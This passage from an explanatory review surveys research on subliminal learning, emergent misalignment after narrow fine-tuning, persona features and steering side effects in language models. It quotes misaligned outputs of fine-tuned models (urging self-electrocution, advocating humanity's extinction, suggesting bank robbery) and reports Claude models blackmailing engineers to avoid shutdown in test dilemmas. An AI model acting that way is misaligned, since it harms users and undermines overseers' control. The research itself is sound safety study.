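Li and colleagues worked out how such a step affects a particular behaviour. They trained a small network, the teacher, to recognise handwritten digits and gave it extra outputs with no task of their own. Training still changed these outputs because they shared a hidden layer with the digit outputs. A second network, the student, was then trained only to match the teacher's extra outputs on random noise. The student recognised 75 per cent of real digits if it began with the teacher's starting weights and 9.5 per cent, about the rate expected from guessing, if it didn't.

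The simplest version has one digit output and one extra output, whose overlap k is the dot product of their gradients. Training the teacher on digits changes its extra output in proportion to k. When the student imitates that change, its digit output changes in proportion to k again, so the total effect is proportional to k². An overlap of either 0.8 or −0.8 gives 0.64. If the student starts from different weights from the teacher's, its own overlap k′ replaces one of the two factors. The product kk′ can have either sign, so the effects of many outputs tend to cancel. The full account replaces k with a table of gradient overlaps, called a kernel.

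The student learned almost nothing about digits when the researchers froze the hidden layer, but it reached 73 per cent accuracy when they trained only that layer. This is good evidence that the effect depends on shared weights. But gradients can overlap in any network whose outputs share a layer, even one with plenty of room for every feature. The kernel account therefore supports interference in a broad sense without showing that crowding causes it. The derivation also assumes small gradient steps, and Li and colleagues extend it to language models largely by analogy.

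### A number that goes with owls

Zur and colleagues proposed a more specific explanation that does involve crowding. The last layer of a language model has one direction for each token (word or word fragment) in its vocabulary. A token's score is the dot product of its direction with the model's final state. A typical vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, but the final state has only thousands of dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles to each other. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck, after softmax, the operation that turns scores into probabilities.

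Raising the score of "owl" should therefore also raise the scores of some unrelated tokens. Zur and colleagues call these tokens, such as "087", entangled. On their account, a teacher model with a preference for owls writes "087" slightly more often. The student learns to give "087" a higher probability, which also raises the probability of "owl".

Without any training, telling Qwen2.5-7B that it loved the number 23 raised its preference for cats from 1 to 90 per cent. Such prompts worked for 12 of 18 animals, compared with 7 for subliminal learning, with some agreement between the two methods in which animals worked. For most animals, the entangled numbers were also more common in that animal's training lists than in the others.

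However, the researchers identified the entangled numbers by telling the model to love an animal and looking for the numbers that became most probable, not by measuring the overlap between output directions. The link between "23" and cats could equally have come from earlier layers. Much of the effect also remained without rare tokens. When the teacher could write only tokens with a probability above 5 per cent, the success rate for owls fell from 60 to about 28 per cent.

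Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, raise two more objections. The first is that subliminal learning still occurred when Simon Schrodi and colleagues left the entangled tokens out of the training data. The second is that if training simply made "cat" more probable, students should sometimes name it as their least favourite animal too, but they never do.

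### Four meanings of "entangled"

Velmurugan (2026) points out in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* that researchers have used "entangled" for at least four different things. Velmurugan measured each of them in two sizes of Llama 3.1, using 18 animals and up to 1,110 numbers that Llama stores as single tokens.

| Measurement | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
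| Agreement between how strongly an animal promotes a number and how strongly the number promotes the animal (correlation) | 0.109 | 0.085 |
| How well the overlap of output directions predicts which numbers promote an animal (correlation) | 0.188 | 0.108 |
| How early the internal state reveals the answer (0 to 1, higher is earlier) | 0.259 | 0.269 |
| How early the internal state controls the answer (same scale) | 0.254 | 0.540 |

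The changes in the first and third rows could be due to chance. For the fourth row, Velmurugan copied the internal state at the end of one number prompt into the same place in another and checked which prompt the answer followed. When the state was copied halfway through the model, the larger model's answer mostly followed it, while the smaller model's answer barely changed. So the larger model settled the answer earlier, but the overlap of its output directions predicted its behaviour less well than in the smaller model, where overlap was already a weak predictor.

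Some models split numbers into digits, which can create a spurious link. In two small Qwen3 models, scoring whole three-digit numbers gave correlations of about −0.05 between the two directions of influence. Mixing numbers of one, two and three digits and averaging the score per digit gave correlations of 0.10 and 0.23. These positive correlations disappeared when Velmurugan compared only numbers of the same length, so they came from differences between short and long numbers.

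All of these measurements concern prompts, not training. Velmurugan also compared them with published results on trained student models for 16 animals. The overlap of output directions correlated with the strength of subliminal learning at 0.56, but this was not significant after correcting for multiple tests.

### Changing the output directions

Madl tested the output layer's role in training by altering that layer. He first trained a teacher model to favour one token, such as "seven" or "owl", then trained a student to match the teacher's probabilities for every other token. In Pythia-410M, a small open model, the student's probability for the excluded token still rose from about 0.00007 to 0.5.

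Madl then removed the part of the token's output direction that it shared with its closest neighbours. The probability fell below 0.001, while removing an equally large random set of directions changed nothing. The student could still learn the token when Madl taught it directly. However, removing part of a direction also shortens it, which could by itself lower the token's probability.

Another test avoids this problem. Madl first calculated how much each of 27 substitute output directions overlapped with the token's neighbours, then gave the token each direction in turn while keeping the trained student fixed. Directions with no overlap produced no leak. The more a direction overlapped, the more training had raised its score, with a correlation of 0.73. He therefore both changed the overlap and predicted the result, as the fourth link of the chain requires.

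But the neighbours were mostly related words. For "seven" they were other number words, and for "owl" they included "eagle" and differently capitalised forms of "owl". The teacher's remaining probabilities therefore contained many hints that a person could recognise. The leak also passed to a model that other developers had trained separately, because different models learn similar neighbours for the same word. This overlap reflects meaning or spelling, and it behaves differently from the owl effect, which rarely passes between models.

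Madl also tested number lists, with a favourite digit as the trait. The student's probability for the digit rose to 0.017, about 110 times its starting level but still small. Removing the overlap eliminated the rise. Here too, 36 of the digit's 40 closest neighbours were other numbers. Madl does not claim that overlap explains most of the effect in the original experiments.

There are also other routes. Madl trained a teacher to agree with users' false claims, then had a student imitate it, leaving out the words that directly express agreement or disagreement. The student still acquired 63 per cent of the teacher's tendency to agree. Leaving out those words' neighbours as well reduced this only to 59 per cent, whereas the same step had almost eliminated the leak for a single token.

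### A direction for liking cats

Blank and colleagues studied Qwen2.5-7B's internal states instead of its output layer. They averaged the states with the instruction to love cats, averaged them again without it, and subtracted the second average from the first. Adding this difference to the model's internal states, a technique called steering, makes the model behave much as if it had received the instruction.

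Students also picked up the preference of a teacher that was steered this way, without any instruction, when they trained on its number lists. When the researchers removed the steering direction from an instructed teacher while it wrote its lists, students picked up almost none of its preference for cats. Training had moved the student's internal states in a similar direction, and undoing that shift removed over half of the preference. Across 16 animals, steering also failed for most of those that students did not learn to prefer.

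These experiments show that one direction affects both the choice of numbers and the choice of animals. This is a kind of overlap, but Blank and colleagues don't explain why the direction has both effects. One clue is that its effect on numbers seems specific to the model. Adding Qwen's own direction helped Qwen predict the number lists of a cat-loving Qwen, but adding OLMo's own directions to OLMo, a different model, made it worse at predicting those lists. Accidental overlap would produce this pattern, since toy networks with different random starts learn different interference weights, but so would any other quirk of how a particular model chooses numbers.

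A single direction can't account for everything that passes from teacher to student. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name. A student trained only on the teacher's number lists answered in French for 23.5 per cent of prompts with female names and none with male names. A link between two tokens doesn't easily explain how the student learned this conditional rule.

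They also trained a teacher to count letters. A student that learned from the teacher's answers to unrelated questions improved from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent on the counting task. The best steering direction they found reached 48.8 per cent. In a harder task, predicting the outputs of a small random network, a student learned some of the skill from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens, but none from the words the teacher wrote.

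### Fewer ways to change

The researchers who trained these students mostly did not adjust all of their weights. They used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves each weight matrix W as it was and learns a correction to it:

W + (α/r)BA

The matrix A takes r dot products with the layer's input, and B turns them into a shift along r output directions. Here r is the rank, and α sets the strength of the correction. For a matrix with 3,584 rows and columns, full fine-tuning adjusts about 12.8 million numbers, while a rank-1 correction adjusts only 7,168.

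In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested many LoRA ranks on Qwen2.5-7B. Subliminal learning was strongest at middle ranks (8 for cats, 64 for eagles) and absent under full fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues also found no subliminal learning under full fine-tuning in three models.

Feng and colleagues showed that the peak at middle ranks came from using one learning rate throughout, because low ranks need a larger one. When they tuned the learning rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as rank increased to 256. On the same 25,800 number lists, a rank-1 student named cats 87 per cent of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3 per cent of the time. For each rank they reported the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer, so these figures indicate how strong transfer can be more than how strong it usually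 is.

LoRA is a form of regularisation, a method that discourages large or complicated changes to a model. Other forms had the same effect. With 10,000 lists, students at rank 256 barely acquired the preference, but adding a penalty on the size of the correction made the preference about as strong as at rank 8, or stronger.

More data had a similar effect. With 500,000 different lists, students acquired the preference at every rank tested and under full fine-tuning. Repeating the same 10,000 lists 40 times was much less effective at the higher ranks. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student with few lists and many adjustable weights can memorise each list separately. Memorising becomes harder with every new list, while a single shift towards liking cats helps to predict all of them. This would explain why limiting the student strengthens the effect, though they present it as a hypothesis.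 *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) similarly treats the student's task as recovering a hidden direction from noisy samples.

Subliminal learning doesn't always require a limit on adaptation, even without a huge number of lists. *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) replaced the teacher's instruction with a direction trained specifically to produce the preference. With this stronger signal, students acquired the preference under full fine-tuning in four models.

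The lists can contain the information even when a student fails to learn from them. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) searched for the instruction that best predicted a set of number lists. In 18 of 20 attempts on Qwen2.5-7B, the recovered instruction named the right animal. The method also worked on lists that had not changed a student's preference. Training only the student's token embeddings then produced subliminal learning in models that had shown no sign of it.

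### The words that both tasks share

Numbers and animals may also become linked through the text around them. Qwen normally receives the system prompt "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud" before every question. Nief and colleagues included this prompt when they trained a rank-32 student on number lists from a teacher that favoured wolves. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers when tested with the prompt and in 12.9 per cent without it, compared with 8.9 per cent before training.

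The researchers also switched the learned correction on and off at individual words. Using it only at the word "Qwen" reproduced most of the effect for cats and eagles, while using it at every other word produced very little. Training had mainly changed how the model processed its own name, which came before both the number lists and the questions about animals.

The update rule predicts some spread from a shared introduction alone, because two prompts that begin with the same words share much of their internal activity. The change could therefore spread from one task to the other through the introduction, with no special overlap between "wolf" and any number. But this would not explain why the student came to like wolves instead of bears. To explain that, the change at "Qwen" must affect numbers in the way that a love of wolves does.

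### Crowding or constraint?

Some overlap must be involved, since training on numbers could not otherwise change an answer about animals, but the evidence that it comes from a shortage of space is weak. In the small digit network that Cloud and colleagues used, the extra outputs were separate from the digit outputs by design, and Madl describes the two sets as orthogonal. The student still learned digits through the layers beneath both sets. Overlapping output directions are therefore not necessary for subliminal learning, although Madl showed that they can cause a leak in language models.

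The limit on adaptation has a much larger demonstrated effect. Every student in Feng's comparison started from the same model, with the same overlaps, and learned from the same lists. Only the training method differed, but the preference for cats ranged from 3 to 87 per cent, so overlap in the starting model can't explain that range.

But a limit on adaptation can't give a student a preference by itself, as the neutral teacher's student shows. Most plausibly, the model's existing connections determine which trait fits the numbers, while the training method and the amount of data determine whether the student adopts that trait or memorises the lists. Nobody has yet varied crowding in the owl experiment while keeping the rank and the data fixed, so we don't know how much crowding contributes to the effect.

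## Is broad misbehaviour after narrow training a case of interference?

Emergent misalignment is more worrying than a fairly harmless preference for owls. It occurs when a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also starts to behave badly on unrelated topics. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. (Fine-tuning is further training on a small, specialised set of examples.) *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the model was then asked questions unrelated to programming, it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and advocated wiping out humanity.

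Training a model to write insecure code can also make it hostile to humanity. The two behaviours look unrelated, so accidental overlap between their features could explain why one leads to the other. But the model could also have learned a connection between them from human writing, since someone who secretly sabotages software may well wish people harm in other ways.

### How often it happens

The rate of misbehaviour depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the original figures as 20 per cent of answers to eight selected questions and 6 per cent of answers to a longer set of 48.

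Training on a narrow subject doesn't by itself cause broad misbehaviour. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or computer-security answers, and separate copies on good answers in the same fields. Each copy answered eight open-ended questions 30 times, and another language model graded the answers. The copies trained on harmful answers gave misaligned answers 17 to 35 per cent of the time, and the others did so at most 0.4 per cent of the time.

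Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same contrast in GPT-4o with eight kinds of advice. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. The effect also appeared when the researchers gave a reasoning model no examples of bad answers and only rewarded it for its own wrong ones.

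Some models hardly change after narrow training. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and discrimination. They scored each model by its increase in misbehaviour as a share of the largest possible increase. A rise from 20 to 60 per cent, for example, would score 0.5, because it is 40 of a possible 80 points. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. They were near zero for copies trained on good answers to the same prompts.

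Both extreme results may partly have other causes. Ministral also lost nearly seven points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may be mistakes rather than misbehaviour. In Qwen3.8-27B, the training method could adjust the attention connections in only 16 of 64 layers, which may have limited the effect of the training.

### Two explanations for the spread

The first explanation is that the features for insecure code happen to overlap with features for other harmful behaviour, because the model had to pack many features into limited space. Training on insecure code would then change those other features too, as with the two arrows on graph paper.

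The second explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a model's representation of a careless or malicious writer. In the texts the model learned from before fine-tuning, people who give one kind of harmful answer tend to give others, so it helps the model to represent what kind of person is writing. Consistently bad answers are evidence that the writer is careless or malicious. Strengthening the representation of such a writer would change the model's answers on every subject it influences.

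Both explanations involve shared representations and require that training on bad code change weights that also affect other answers. They differ on why writing bad code and giving those other answers share representations. This is the distinction Ivanov and colleagues draw between incidental and structural interference.

If accidental overlap between features is the cause, the training should affect harmless behaviour as well as harmful behaviour, and it should affect different things in models with different random starts. If the cause is that the model represents a kind of writer, the misbehaviour should spread to things such a writer would do, and the spread should depend on why the bad answers seem to have been given.

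Betley and colleagues tested the role of apparent intent by training on nearly the same insecure code, but with the user asking for it to teach a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared. This is good evidence for an inferred character, because supplying flawed code for a course isn't malicious. It isn't conclusive, because the request also changes the internal states on which training acts, so it may change which features overlap.

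Nadaf repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model, with mixed results. Apparent intent had a small effect on the direction of training. The first step on insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on the teaching version did, by about 7 per cent of the push common to both. However, a step on ordinary, harmless chat pushed it further than insecure code did, which neither the code's content nor its apparent intent would lead one to expect. Apparent intent also did not have the expected effect on behaviour. After 375 steps, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent for those trained on the teaching version.

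### Features that stand for characters

Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's internal states to find out what changes inside a misaligned model. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after training on bad answers, then steered the original model with each one. Ten features affected misalignment most.

The strongest of the ten features responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, and to prompts that try to get around a model's restrictions by giving it a new identity. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others respond to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice. Adding the toxic persona direction to the internal states of the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting the direction from those of misaligned models made them behave better. The feature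 also became more active when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, even though the models gave no misaligned answers in the tests at that level.

Other features became less active, and OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examines the 1,000 whose activity fell most. Many of those that could restore good behaviour respond to advice, explanations or the answers in question-and-answer texts. The feature whose activity fell most is most active at the marker where the assistant's reply begins. Strengthening it reduced misaligned answers to below 1 per cent in all the misaligned models, without making them incoherent. Weakening such features in the original model was much less effective at causing misalignment. So a shift towards a malicious character seems to involve both strengthening that character and weakening the usual assistant.

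Steering shows that these directions can control misbehaviour, but not why training on bad car advice strengthens them. Steering would give the same results if car advice and a toxic persona overlapped only by accident.

The feature descriptions favour the explanation that the model infers a character, but the selection method partly guarantees this. Wang and colleagues kept the features that were best at producing malicious answers, so many of them would be expected to respond to malicious characters. Vetter and colleagues classified the 200 features that rose most and the 200 that fell most in their models. Most had no obvious connection to alignment, and many concerned the structure of prompts or particular words.

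They also tested whether steering with any strongly changed feature would produce misaligned answers. They compared features whose descriptions suggested a link to misalignment against 50 random features per model from the same lists of most-changed features. In the three models compared, the chosen features produced misaligned answers at average rates of 2.2 to 4.6 per cent, and the random ones at 0.2 per cent or less. A feature's meaning therefore helps to predict its effect on behaviour. But how far training had moved a feature didn't predict how well it worked in steering, so the persona features are a small part of what training changed.

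### From the features back to web pages

If the persona features existed before fine-tuning, the models presumably learned them from ordinary text. Vetter and colleagues searched for the kind of text involved. The models' training data isn't public, so they ranked a million web pages from an open collection by how strongly each page activated 23 features that could cause misalignment.

The top pages included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces on many topics. This is consistent with the features representing a kind of speaker or tone more than a subject, but it doesn't show that the models learned the features from pages like these.

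The researchers then tried to cause misalignment by training models on the pages themselves. For three of the features, they cleaned up the text of the pages and paired each page with a question it could answer. The resulting models were incoherent more often than they were misaligned. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6 per cent, in a model that was incoherent 32 per cent of the time.

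The result changed when GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, wrote a new question and answer using each page only as inspiration. After training on a thousand of these pairs, Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, gave misaligned answers 10.4 per cent of the time but stayed mostly coherent. Training on pairs inspired by random pages produced 4.0 per cent misaligned answers, so the subject matter contributed, but so did the question-and-answer format or the machine-written style.

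Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing character to the assistant's role. A villainous answer to a user's question gives reason to expect that the assistant is a villain, while a story about a villain does not. This would explain why the pages failed, but so would the mismatch between web text and the format these models expect.

The pairs also worked across models: those inspired by pages that activated a Gemma 3 feature made up to 10.8 per cent of the older Gemma 2's answers misaligned. A connection that existed only because of one model's random initialisation should not carry over like this, and the owl preference rarely does. The two Gemma models come from the same developer, but emergent misalignment has also appeared in GPT-4o, Llama and Qwen models, so it is unlikely to be an accident of how one model stores features.

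### Blocking the features during training

Steering a finished model can't show that a feature was needed for the misalignment to develop. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tested this by stopping chosen features from changing during training. They first compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after training on bad financial advice and found 20 features that could both cause and reverse misalignment. They then trained the original model again with an extra penalty:

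total loss = ordinary loss + λ × penalty

For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty is

ReLU(z − z₀)²

where z is its activity in the model being trained and z₀ its activity in the original model on the same text. If the activity rises from 2 to 5, the penalty is 9. If it falls, the penalty is zero. Features that fall with misalignment have the reverse penalty, and λ sets the strength of the whole term.

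Without the penalty, training on bad financial advice made 40 per cent of answers to other questions misaligned. A very strong penalty cut this to 2.8 per cent, but 12 per cent of the answers were then incoherent. The same 20 features also worked for other kinds of training, and blocking them at a more moderate setting reduced misalignment by an average of 93 per cent across six subjects. The models still learned to give the bad advice in their training data, with only a 4 per cent drop, and incoherent answers rose by less than three percentage points. Blocking random features did not have the same effect.

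This comes close to establishing the fourth link of the chain, because the behaviour changed when the researchers blocked the route. It also shows that a model can learn to give bad financial advice without becoming broadly misaligned. But the penalty would work equally well whether training on bad financial advice had strengthened those 20 features by accident or because of what they mean.

The misalignment returned after more passes through the training data, even when all the layers after the blocked one were frozen. Restoring the original model's internal state at the blocked layer removed the misalignment, so it had probably returned through other features in that layer or earlier ones. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found some of these features and showed that blocking them too kept misalignment lower. One accidental overlap could not easily explain these results, but many small ones could, and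 so could a character that the model represents through many features.

Nadaf blocked a set of directions with a clearer link to character. To find these directions, he gave Qwen2.5-14B the same answer twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once as carefully cautious. The answer was identical, so the difference between the model's internal states came from the description. He did this for four subjects, including code and medicine, and the resulting sets of directions overlapped by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with less than 0.001 for random sets.

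He then removed the directions common to the four subjects from the model's internal states throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left them at 27.5 per cent. Adding the common directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time.

This is better evidence for an inferred character than most steering experiments, because Nadaf defined the directions by who was speaking and fixed them before any fine-tuning. But he probably removed more than the tendency of the bad behaviour to spread, because the model also stopped learning the narrow bad advice, and its success rate at that task fell from 0.90 to zero. The random directions may also have carried much less of the model's activity than the ones he removed. Nadaf treats the fact that these directions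 existed before fine-tuning as evidence for an inferred character, but accidental overlaps would exist then too.

In another experiment, Nadaf varied the number of subjects in the training data. If bad answers are evidence about the writer, bad answers in four subjects should be stronger evidence than the same amount of text in one. On his main measure, which tracks the probability of misaligned answers, training on four subjects together had a slightly larger effect than combining four separately trained models. When he also took the probability of good answers into account, the result reversed. Training on four subjects produced misaligned answers 26.9 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 15.4 per cent for training on one, but the difference could be due to chance.

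### More than one bad character

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuned models misbehave more on questions that resemble the training data, while models merely told to be evil show no consistent pattern of this kind. Li, Dai and colleagues therefore argue against the idea, suggested by the word "persona", that a fine-tuned model has turned evil in general.

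The form of the training data also mattered. When the researchers put the same content into code instead of ordinary advice, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5 per cent on average. In Olmo-3.1-32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, bad medical and bad financial advice shifted the internal states in similar directions, with a cosine of 0.77. The cosine between the shifts from bad medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice raised its misalignment from 4.5 to 15.3 per cent, whereas removing the bad-medical-advice direction lowered it to 1.3 per cent.

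*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) also reports a difference from role-play. Models trained on insecure code gave ratings that bunched near the top of the scale, unlike ordinary models playing toxic characters.

These results count against the idea that every kind of bad data brings out the same evil character, but they are compatible with there being several characters. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code more often expressed a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful recommendations. A saboteur and a careless adviser might differ in that way. But the explanation becomes very hard to refute if researchers can propose a new character for every new pattern. To test it, they would have to say beforehand which behaviour a given dataset should produce.

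### Tests that could tell them apart

Comparing models of different sizes is a rough test of whether crowding causes emergent misalignment. Hu and colleagues found less overlap between facts in larger models, so if crowding is the cause, larger models should be less susceptible. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation between size and susceptibility. Qwen3 scored 0.236 with 8 billion parameters and 0.197 with 32 billion, while Gemma 3 scored 0.217 with 4 billion and 0.220 with 12 billion. This is only weak evidence against crowding, because larger models may also represent more features and the researchers trained each combination only once.

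A better test would compare features that overlap equally with the trained one but differ in meaning. Suppose a feature for bad medical advice has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with one feature for cruelty and with another for gardening. After training the model on bad medical advice, researchers would measure how much its behaviour had changed in relation to cruelty and to gardening. Similar changes would be evidence that accidental overlap causes the spread. A much larger change in cruelty would mean that the overlap between these features is not enough to explain it.

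The researchers should match the features' directions rather than their gradients. If two responses have gradients that overlap equally with that of the trained response, a small gradient step changes both equally, regardless of their meaning. Matching gradients would therefore hide the difference the researchers are looking for. They would also need to repeat the test in models trained from different random starts to see whether the same features overlap each time.

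Existing tests mostly cannot detect harmless side effects, because they consist of questions chosen to bring out harmful behaviour. If training on insecure code also made a model more interested in gardening, these tests would miss it. The fact that researchers have found mainly harmful changes is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the model has inferred a character.

The evidence favours shared meaning over accidental overlap in storage as the explanation for broad misbehaviour after narrow training. The effect recurs in models from different developers, it depends on apparent intent in at least the original experiment, and directions defined by the speaker's character can produce or prevent it. It is interference in the broad sense, since training on one subject changes answers about another through shared representations, but nobody has shown that the representations are shared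 because the model lacks space.

### Good behaviour that doesn't spread

Like bad behaviour, good behaviour sometimes spreads beyond the subject it was trained on. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on just 120 examples of secure code. This almost eliminated its misaligned answers on other subjects. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well.

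*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in fictional ethical dilemmas, where they had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Training directly on similar dilemmas improved the models' scores on that test but not on separate audits of their behaviour. Training them to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas cut their own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing the dilemma.

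Overlap alone doesn't explain why bad behaviour would spread further than good behaviour, because the dot product of two gradients is the same in both directions. But the update also depends on the size of the error. If a model already gives good answers, training on more of them changes it little, while training on bad answers changes it a lot. This would explain why secure code had such a strong effect on a misaligned model and why it would have little effect on a well-behaved one. It doesn't explain why one kind of good training spread further than another in Claude.

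One possible explanation, which these experiments don't establish, is that the model infers a character from its training examples. Refusing to blackmail anyone in a test-like story is consistent with many characters, including one that behaves well only in such stories. Giving thoughtful advice about a range of dilemmas is better evidence of a character who cares about ethics.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) provides a more direct sign that meaning affects what spreads. Before alignment training, Li, Wichers and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed how the model should behave and why. Two models that then received identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on. The documents changed the models' weights, and probably the overlaps between their features too, but those changes came from the documents'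 discussion of the model's values.

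## Does closeness between directions predict side effects?

Steering is a more direct test of whether neighbouring features move together than training is. Training changes many weights at once, which makes it hard to tell which overlap an effect came through. Steering, which researchers also used on the persona features, leaves the weights alone and adds one chosen direction to a layer's state, h, while the model runs:

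h′ = h + αv

Here v is a direction of length one, and α is the strength of the push. For the two arrows on the graph paper, a push of 1 along A raises the reading for B by 0.8. Later layers may cancel the change, so researchers must also check what the model writes.

Unwanted side effects of steering are well known. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi et al., 2026) cites a direction for happiness that led a model to comply with harmful requests, and one for awareness of gender bias that worsened age bias. It is less clear whether the cosine between two directions can predict such effects.

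### Unrelated features that overlap

Gong and colleagues ran the steering test most relevant to accidental overlap, because they chose features that overlapped but seemed unrelated. They used sparse autoencoders to pick 180 target features in Pythia-70M and 480 in GPT-2, both small models. For each target, they selected other features with dissimilar written descriptions from five bands of overlap, the lowest with a cosine of 0 to 0.1 and the highest with a cosine above 0.4. Strong overlap was uncommon. In one layer of Pythia-70M, 85.5 per cent of pairs had a cosine below 0.1.

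A language model wrote unfinished sentences that the target's typical words would complete, such as "After a long flight, we finally arrived in" for a place. The researchers then steered with the seemingly unrelated feature and measured how far the next-word predictions moved towards the target's typical words.

The shift grew with the overlap in both models, even after Gong and colleagues adjusted for how similar the descriptions were. For example, steering Pythia-70M with a feature for certain surnames raised the probability of "Berlin" after "In the next week, we will go to" by 2.5 percentage points. Effects in GPT-2 were roughly a hundred times smaller than in Pythia-70M. The gap shrank to about tenfold when the researchers left out targets that hardly responded to their own directions.

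Two aspects of the method may make the effects look larger or cleaner than they are. The researchers tried many steering strengths for each sentence, from −20 to 20, and kept the best result, which can make any direction look effective. The comparison with random features is therefore more informative than the size of the shift. Their main measure also gives credit for words that only resemble the target's words. In one example, the target was expressions of sadness, but steering made GPT-2 more likely to say that a woman who had heard bad news felt "grateful", "blessed" or "excited". The steering feature in that example responded to good and bad outcomes of events, so it may also have been related to sadness.

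When Gong and colleagues steered with directions calculated from the gradients of a feature's most typical words, steering was about ten times as effective, but the effect hardly depended on the overlap between the features. The target's own gradient worked less well than those of the other features, although it should have worked best if overlap with the target were the cause.

### Do the same overlaps matter in larger models?

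Gong and colleagues also tested whether overlaps in the two small models could predict effects in larger ones. They collected words that strongly activated the overlapping features and placed them in front of prompts for Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (9 billion). They then measured how often words of the target type rose into the model's 30 most likely next words. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, for the largest model.

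| Target type | Target's own words | High-overlap words | Lower-overlap words | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 37.2 | 28.2 | 23.1 | 24.5 |
| Numbers | 25.6 | 8.9 | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| Science | 67.3 | 48.2 | 43.6 | 42.2 |
| People | 46.3 | 21.9 | 21.1 | 19.6 |
| Animals | 49.3 | 32.8 | 30.8 | 31.4 |
| Emotions | 51.5 | 44.9 | 40.6 | 40.4 |
| Colours | 76.9 | 19.1 | 17.9 | 18.4 |
| Times | 78.3 | 36.9 | 36.7 | 37.7 |

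Random words achieved most of the success that high-overlap words did. Across the three larger models, high-overlap words did significantly better than random ones in 15 of 24 comparisons, but only by 1.3 to 6.0 percentage points in those 15, and typically by about 2. In the small models, where the researchers had measured the overlaps, high-overlap words did significantly better in only 8 of 16 comparisons and scored below random words in 7.

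Some of the pattern seems to carry over, but the effect is small and unreliable. Adding words before a prompt is also a less precise test than steering, because the words activate many features besides the intended one.

Gradient steering looked far more successful in the two smaller models. For types such as places, names and emotions, it brought suitable words into the ten most likely in over 95 per cent of cases. However, the researchers had tuned the strength of each push, and the pushes also disturbed other abilities. Even at a quarter of their original strength, 149 of 174 gradient directions lowered Llama's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages.

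### Were the features really unrelated?

Two features that overlap in several models may do so for a reason. Gong and colleagues collected 459,229 pairs that overlapped strongly in both small models but had very different descriptions. They asked two language models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5-mini, to look for a less obvious relation, such as a shared theme or a cause and its effect. At least one of the two language models found a plausible relation in 27.7 per cent of the pairs.

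The judges often disagreed about which pairs were related. GPT-5-mini labelled 26.8 per cent of the pairs as related, and DeepSeek-V3 labelled 9.5 per cent. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.41 for the pairs from Pythia-70M and 0.22 for those from GPT-2.

Some of the relations came from spelling. For example, one feature responded to playing cards and another to economic studies, including work by an author named Card. Neither judge found any relation in other pairs, such as New Guinea and file compression, or Beethoven and expressions of frustration. Gong and colleagues suggest that Beethoven's deafness might connect the last pair, but if links this loose count, it is hard to call any two features unrelated.

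A second test was less open to such guesses. The researchers matched 3,800 strongly overlapping pairs with pairs whose descriptions were about equally similar but whose cosine was below 0.1. GPT-5-mini chose the overlapping pair as more closely related 64.3 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent expected by chance. Overlap therefore reflects a little relatedness that the descriptions miss.

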